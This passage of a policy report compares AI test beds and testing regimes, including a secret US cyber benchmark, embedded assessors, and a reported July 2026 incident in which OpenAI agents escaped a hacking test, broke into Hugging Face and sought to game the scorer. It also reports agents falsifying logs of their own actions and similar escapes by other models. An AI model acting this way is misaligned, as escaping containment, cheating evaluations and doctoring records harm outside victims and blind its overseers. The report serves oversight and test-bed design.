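It is too early to say whether the money was well spent. The four projects reached their halfway point in October 2025, according to Taisch, Cimati and colleagues in *xTEF*. At a meeting in Milan that month, clients described how the tests had helped them, but the organisers presented these accounts as success stories, so they are weak evidence about the typical client. Participants also discussed the need to coordinate European and national funding to keep the facilities going. Trust-IT Services, a company that helps coordinate the projects, plans an impact assessment based on performance indicators. The number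 of serious flaws that developers found and fixed would be a more informative indicator than the number of clients, which would be easy to collect.

### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore took a cheaper approach and built no facility. In February 2025 its digital regulator, IMDA, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot with the AI Verify Foundation, a body that IMDA set up to promote AI testing. They matched 17 organisations that used generative AI, such as Standard Chartered bank and Changi General Hospital, with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair tested a real application instead of a model on its own.

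The pilot's main report, published in May 2025, is mostly about practical difficulties. Participants had to work out which risks mattered for each application, because general benchmarks rarely matched those risks. Few had suitable test data, so they often had to create it. The report recommends testing intermediate steps as well as the final answer, because checking only the answer could hide the cause of a mistake. In an assistant like Copilot, one such step is the search that selects which emails the model receives. Testers also relied on language models to grade answers, and the report warns that people need to check the grading.

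In July 2025 the two bodies followed the pilot with a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It also accepts agents, and it covers risks such as data leaks and prompt injection. It is closer to a service that matches testers with AI systems than to a sandbox that relaxes legal rules.

| | Mjölnir | EU facilities | Singapore's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | Energy | Farming, health, manufacturing, cities | Any |
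| What people test | Uploaded models | AI software and robots close to market | Applications built on generative AI |
| Who tests | The user, with the platform's attacks | The facility's partners, with the developer | A private testing firm |
| Best suited to | Comparing models | Trying a product in realistic conditions | Learning how to test an application |

Each pair in Singapore chose its own tests, so the results cannot be used to rank products. The pilot did show that a government can get applications tested without owning a laboratory, if enough competent testing firms exist.

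### Several test beds or one

The best argument for testing by sector is that the tests can be more realistic. Idaho National Laboratory has a full-scale experimental power grid that can operate at up to 138,000 volts, which an all-purpose national facility probably wouldn't have. The laboratory also runs TAIGR, a voluntary programme for testing grid AI. Huffman reports that at the programme's first workshop, in 2025, many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their AI tools.

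Specialists can also work out what harm a model's mistakes would cause. Suppose an attack makes a demand forecast 500 megawatts too low. A general test bed could report the size of the error, but grid engineers would ask how much generating capacity the operator keeps in reserve. If the reserve is 800 megawatts, the attack costs the operator money, but if it is only 300, some customers may lose power. The same error can therefore be tolerable for one utility and dangerous for another.

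The drawback is duplicated effort, which is already visible within energy. In addition to the work at Livermore and Idaho, Sandia is developing STAISYS, which places AI in simulated energy systems and attacks it, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* explains. The National Laboratory of the Rockies offers red-team tests of AI models on its own cyber range, according to NLR's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*. In Europe, Futurium's *Energy AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities* describes three EU-funded projects that are each developing a facility for energy AI. Some of this variety is useful, because simulations are easy to repeat and tests on a real grid show what the simulations left out. But each team also has to build or adapt its own attacks, and a utility may be unable to compare results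 from two laboratories.

CESER funds both Livermore's test beds and STAISYS, and its limited budget makes the overlap harder to justify. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $27 million for technology development, which has to cover AI test beds along with research on wildfires, attacks on substations and other hazards. The office's total budget would fall by 16%, to about $160 million. The department also promises to work more with industry to get companies to use the test beds.

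Most of a test bed's cost is fixed, so the cost per model falls as more models are tested. A test bed that costs $5 million a year spends $100,000 per model if it tests 50 and $5,000 if it tests 1,000. A small market also makes it harder to keep results confidential. If only two vendors sell a certain kind of grid software and the test bed publishes their average score, each can work out the other's score from its own.

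A national body could do the work that sectors have in common. Hospitals and utilities may use the same language model, so the body could test it once for prompt injection and maintain the common attacks and software, much as NIST does with Dioptra. Sector test beds could then put the model into a realistic hospital or control room and measure the consequences. Europe set up its four facilities first and is now trying to add such coordination. Adra's *CoordinaTEF* describes a project that looks for problems common to the four and develops joint solutions, partly to save the cost of solving each problem four times.

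## The classified US testing framework of 2026, and testers inside companies

A shared test bed helps buyers only if they can see the results. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a test of AI models that is largely secret because it measures how well the models can hack. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside testers access to their internal systems.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to set up a secret benchmark and a voluntary framework. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

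A "classified benchmarking process" assesses the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. The order does not define that label, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold is also classified.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. These partners get the model early so they can strengthen their defences before criminals have an equally good hacking tool.

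Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe them as a period before public release. A month is probably long enough to run existing tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day for Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range. But the institute took five months to build that range, so a month is too short to replace a test that a new model has made too easy.

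The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Developers can refuse early access but cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agency could presumably test a model after its release, as any customer can, though by then the trusted partners would have lost their head start. Developers may also be afraid to refuse early access. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials on their security.

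The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

The benchmark covers only hacking ability, so a model that is easy to hijack could still escape the label.

### The pause in CAISI's reports

CAISI had published some of its findings, including its comparison of DeepSeek with American rivals. A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, one of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. The pause came amid worries that people could use advanced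 models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter published on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Supporters of a public test bed make much the same argument.

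The pause was only partial. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August, and new guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. Yet ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Both accounts could be right if the pause applied mainly to reviews of American models. A company could then read the government's assessment of a Chinese model but not of the American alternatives. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

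The centre has no permanent director, and its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. The critics' fear would matter less if the centre published its methods and results, because outsiders could then check them.

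### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would see the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies outside the briefings could therefore find it complicated to decide whether to join.

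Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended or heard about the meetings. They told Axios for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. The government would keep models in high-security storage and log who used them. It wanted versions as close as possible to the ones the public would get, which makes sense because testing an early version may reveal little about the finished model.

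The framework exempts open models, which anyone can download (see also Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). This is odd from a security standpoint, because nobody can recall an open model after people have copied it, whereas a developer can withdraw or change a closed one. But several leading open models are Chinese, and their developers are unlikely to give them to the NSA before release. A review of open models might therefore have slowed mainly American ones.

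Developers of open models were also largely absent from the August preview. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules.

### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports the group's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access. The order's text rules out compulsory approval, but outsiders cannot check whether officials follow it. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had also called for the framework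 to be published.

In mid-September, the government released 132 pages, but officials had blanked out nearly everything of interest (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Marcus learned little more than the names of two senior technology officials who took part in the discussions.

The government then refused to release key documents, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government provided an index of 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page. The table is based on the summary in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

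| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protection of internal advice |
| A draft executive order from May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Protection of internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law and confidential business information |

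In the index, the first message about trusted partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing partners before they had settled the rules. The government also says that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. Developers therefore probably propose their own customers, and a small utility that has never bought from them may have less chance of early access. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

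### The arguments over secrecy

The October letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But in August an official implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified and that the White House just did not want to "broadcast" it. The national security exemption covers only classified information, so either the government classified the framework later or the official was imprecise.

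Keeping the benchmark itself secret makes sense, because a realistic hacking test may contain working attacks, some on flaws that nobody has fixed. Developers who knew the threshold could also tune a model to fall just below it. NIST likewise keeps the photographs in its face recognition tests secret, but it publishes the rules, the scoring method and each developer's results. The NSA could publish more about its procedure without revealing any attacks. The framework is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality and intellectual property, so at least some of its seven pages could probably be published without helping hackers.

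Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and said the country cannot regulate such an important technology with rules that are both secret and voluntary. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy invites corruption as well as mistakes that openness could prevent. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on federal standards. Foreign developers may also face difficulties at home if they submit a model to an American intelligence agency.

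The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the problem that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Security agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

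These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. But they depend on the government, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them, so they would be more independent of developers than of the NSA. A second team could still catch technical mistakes, such as the misconfigured router in the Zero Energy range.

### Who learns what from a secret test

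A developer that takes part can learn whether its model is covered. It may also learn how the model performed, but only if officials consider the assessment appropriate to share. Without the details, the developer would know that the government was worried but not which abilities to restrict.

The trusted partners get the model itself, which is probably more useful to them than a score. A bank can use it to search its own software for flaws and repair any it finds.

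Other buyers learn almost nothing, because the government has not said which models are covered. Even a published label would have limited use. A hospital choosing an office assistant would know that the underlying model is good at hacking, but not whether the assistant would leak patients' records. The public cannot tell whether the reviews have found serious dangers, whether they have led to any changes, or whether the government treats competing companies alike.

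### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In an *embedded assessment*, independent testers get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, much as an employee would. They usually work in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026. In that assessment, a staff member of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

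That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents that had broken into another company. They could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The heads of both companies then promised to host more assessments. The table compares the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) with what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

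| | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Several organisations where one lacks the expertise |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | Equal to that of staff who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| Publishing | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays | A detailed report at least every three months |
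| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow cuts | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Narrow cuts, with a note on whether they affect the conclusions |

Anthropic's terms for METR do not apply to its other evaluators, who get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

Redaction is the hardest part because a company has a good reason to remove the details of a weakness it has not yet fixed, but may be tempted to use the same reason to hide an embarrassing finding. Under the recommended rule, readers would at least know that something important was missing. Charnock and colleagues also want assessors to take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, as the practice matures, to a government body.

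Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but METR depends on a voluntary arrangement and lacks the examiners' legal powers. A company that disliked a report could narrow the next assessment or decline to host one. Companies also take a risk, because assessors in their offices may come across trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors and making them wait before working for a competitor.

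### Auditors by the end of the year

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary safety pact from September. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had still not said how it would monitor whether companies kept to the pact.

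Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Companies may need that time to prepare, but an auditor who starts before the standards are issued will have to judge each company largely by its own rules.

Security tests can reveal weaknesses that audits miss. An auditor might confirm that a company reviews its agents' activity every day, as it promised, without checking whether the reviewers would notice a skilled attack. An embedded assessor could stage such an attack to test this.

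### What a shared test bed would add

A test bed normally receives a finished model or product, so its testers cannot see how closely the developer monitors its own agents or what those agents are allowed to do. METR could find the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring only because it had access to the systems. A public test bed would also struggle to match the NSA's benchmark, because the NSA can draw on secret knowledge of foreign hackers and test a dangerous model before anyone else has it.

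But neither route produces results that buyers can easily compare. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI work under different terms, so if a report lists ten weaknesses at one company and three at the other, the first may simply have let its assessors examine more. A test bed could run the same attacks on both companies' products and repeat them a year later to see whether either had improved. It could also test products these schemes will probably never cover, such as a car's sign recognition, a utility's demand forecast or an open model that a hospital has adapted.

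Embedded assessors could help keep such a test bed up to date. If they found a new way past one company's monitoring, testers could try it there on other agent systems after the company had fixed the problem. The company would have to share the details with the testers, even if it removed those details from the public report.

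## When the test environment fails: the July 2026 OpenAI incident and the design of test beds

A test bed for advanced AI may hold models that can break into computers, tools for doing so, and details of unfixed security flaws. If its isolation fails, the damage can reach outsiders, as it did in July 2026 while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

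The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI ran it without many of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but the isolation failed, and hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents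 discussed came from those 198.

The agents were trying to cheat. They soon learned how to produce the hidden texts, but they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the texts were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but most of those in contact with the group joined in.

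The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied passwords and keys. They also opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. The company rebuilt the affected machines and informed the police. The commercial AI models it first tried for its investigation refused to analyse the attack commands, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Test bed operators would be wise to have such a model ready.

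OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One team had also seen agents reach the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related problem in early July did not grasp its significance. OpenAI paused some of its training and restricted access to the research model that had led the attack. It now requires this monitoring in all tests where its more capable models use tools.

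### The legal aftermath

On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits OpenAI made from those practices, and $2,500 for each violation.

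OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The two sides also seem to disagree about who discovered the loss of control. The complaint states that OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, but OpenAI wrote in August that one of its own security alerts revealed it on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the break-in public.

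*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers these tests. If it does, the Act may do little to regulate how developers secure the places where they do their most dangerous testing.

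### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations from a testing partner's environment. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the connection open. The incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. The review left out some sessions, and in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which dated from January.

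Google's Gemini got into three organisations' systems in May, during tests by the security company Irregular. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares these cases. Here too, the test environment had an internet connection it should not have had. Google says the model stopped each time, but it had already gained access. Little else is public, because Google has published no technical report.

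Government testers have had trouble as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test at the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. OpenAI has since disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

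Only the OpenAI agents had to defeat a working barrier. In the Anthropic and Google tests, somebody had left a connection open, and a simple check beforehand would probably have prevented the harm.

### How to build a safer test bed

A test bed needs its own security engineering, even if it exists only to study the security of other systems. Raftari, of Walsh College in Michigan, proposes detailed precautions. He has not tested them as a whole, but several resemble changes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since made.

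The test network should have no route to real systems. Agents can attack simulated companies and decoy websites, using invented identities and passwords that don't work outside the network. Testers should check that no invented target shares its name with a real one, since Anthropic and Google each had a case in which a fictional company did.

Testers need to measure whether the network is offline before and throughout each run, because a statement that it is offline is not enough. They can also test how the agent reacts when such a statement is wrong by telling it that it is offline and then letting it find a decoy internet. A well-behaved agent would stop and report the contradiction.

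The monitoring, the records and the off switch belong on a separate control network that the agents cannot reach. Suppose an agent has to get past two barriers, each of which fails for one agent in 100. If the failures are independent, one agent in 10,000 gets past both. In a test with 10,000 agents, the chance that at least one escapes is about 63%. If both barriers depend on the same server and always fail together, about 100 agents escape. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and those that found a weakness passed it on to others, so even a very small failure rate per agent can be too high.

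Testers should decide in advance what will stop a test. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is much better than waiting days, but an agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour. Raftari therefore wants software to block forbidden actions before they take effect. He also wants agents to have an accepted way to give up, which could have reduced the pressure to cheat on the 198 unsolved tasks.

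Safeguards can stay on unless the test is meant to measure raw hacking ability. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack the test infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT.

Finally, the operator should have a duty to report incidents. Raftari recommends that contracts between developers and testers set deadlines for notifying each other. Victims should also be told quickly. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, within three days of finding the incidents, but the earliest had happened in April. Deadlines that start at discovery are of little use if nobody checks the records for three months. Incidents should be reported publicly as well. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost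 control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

### What a test result can support

Even a test that harms nobody can mislead people about how safe a product is. *AI Sandboxes*, by Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) of Fujitsu's European research company, offers a method for deciding how much a test result proves. It defines a sandbox as any controlled environment with a boundary and a way of recording evidence, so a test bed can contain one or more sandboxes.

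Their sandbox has eight parts. For an office assistant, these might be:

- the system under test, which is the assistant with its tools
- the environment, such as a simulated office
- the boundary that keeps the assistant inside
- the conditions that testers can vary, such as the emails it receives
- the monitors that record what it does
- the means of intervention, such as an off switch
- the saved evidence, including software versions and logs
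- the remaining risk, such as attacks that nobody tried.

The framework grades the evidence on fifteen dimensions. The table groups them by the question they help to answer.

| Question | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Can testers run the experiment safely and repeat it? | Control over scenarios, observability, containment, reproducibility, portability of scenarios |
| Does it resemble real use? | Sensors and surroundings, timing, networks, physical machinery, use of real software and hardware, evidence that results carry over |
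| Does it include things going wrong? | Attacks and faults |
| Can it grow, and can others check it? | Scalability, openness, records of approvals and risks |

Each dimension gets a grade of Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent. A dimension counts as Absent if the public evidence is too thin to judge it. Each grade applies to a particular claim, so the same test can be strong evidence for one claim and useless for another.

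To judge a claim, reviewers first pick the dimensions it cannot do without. The claim then gets the lowest grade among them. In symbols, if *e*(*d*) is the grade of dimension *d* and Rel(*D*) is the set of dimensions that claim *D* needs, the highest grade the claim can get is

*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), over all *d* in Rel(*D*).

One of the paper's four examples is an agent similar to Copilot that does well in WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, and ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools. Its developer wants to claim that it can safely use people's real accounts. The logs are complete and others can repeat the test, so observability and reproducibility are Strong. But the testers never hid instructions in what the agent read, so the evidence on attacks is Weak. They also left out irreversible actions, such as real payments, so the evidence that the results carry over to real accounts is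 Weak too. Nothing shows that permission limits would hold on real accounts, so containment is Absent. Because the lowest grade is Absent, the test gives no support to the claim.

The first row below is the paper's example. The other rows show how a developer might improve the evidence, with invented grades.

| Evidence | Containment | Attacks | Carries over to real use | Grade of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
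| Original test | Absent | Weak | Weak | Absent |
| Add thorough prompt injection tests | Absent | Strong | Weak | Absent |
| Also test permission limits on real accounts | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Also run a supervised trial with real users | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |

The prompt injection tests are valuable, but they do not raise the grade until the developer has also addressed containment. Running the original test more times would not raise it either. The developer could instead claim only that the agent completes tasks with simulated tools, which the original test supports well.

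The rule prevents a high average from hiding a serious gap, but it has limits. A grade is not a probability that the product is safe, and several Strong grades do not prove that it is. Reviewers can also disagree about which dimensions a claim needs, and a vendor would be tempted to leave out those on which its product does badly. Singh and colleagues forbid leaving out a dimension unless the claim doesn't depend on it, but somebody independent has to enforce this.

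Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. A test bed that stores its logs where agents can change them could therefore report a good result for a model that cheated.

### A few shared facilities or many small ones

The incidents can support the case for a few well-built public facilities. A permanent staff with a fixed checklist should catch mistakes like those in the Anthropic and Google tests. Small testing companies may struggle to pay for separate networks, constant monitoring and repeated checks, but a shared facility could spread the cost over many tests.

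However, money and expertise do not guarantee success. OpenAI has plenty of both, and the UK's AI Security Institute is a specialist. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that better isolation helps, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

An escape from a shared facility would also be worse, because the facility could hold several companies' models, along with attack tools and details of unpublished security flaws. The July agents became much more dangerous when they found a way to combine their work across tests that should have been separate. Models from different developers might do the same if they ran on shared machines.

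The choice between many improvised test sites and one shared facility depends on how likely a serious escape is and how much damage it would do. Suppose 20 improvised sites each have a 5% chance per year of a serious escape, which makes one escape a year on average. A shared facility with a 1% chance per year would be safer unless its escape would do more than 100 times as much damage. These numbers are invented, and nobody yet has good ones. Anthropic's rate of one run in 23,500 covers only the incidents in its first review, and OpenAI's count of more than 80 is hard to interpret without the number of tests.

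The facilities could share designs, staff and inspections without putting everything in one place. Each test could run on its own machines, and the operator could delete the model afterwards and store records of unpublished flaws elsewhere. This would keep most of the benefits of sharing and reduce the damage from any one failure, so it looks like the best option on present evidence.

A public test bed for finished products would not have prevented the July incident. The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the test took place on OpenAI's own systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a dangerous model can do harm during training or internal tests. For a public test bed to cover such tests, developers would have to run the riskiest ones there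 or let its inspectors check their own facilities.

Shared and private sites could provide better evidence by reporting every escape and near miss, along with the number of runs. Testers could also ask capable agents to break out of copies of each type of facility, with decoys in place of the real internet, and measure how often the agents succeed and how soon staff notice. If most failures come from open connections and other simple mistakes, the case for a few professional facilities is strong. If agents often defeat barriers that were working properly, it would be safer to keep the most powerful models apart, however well any single facility is run.
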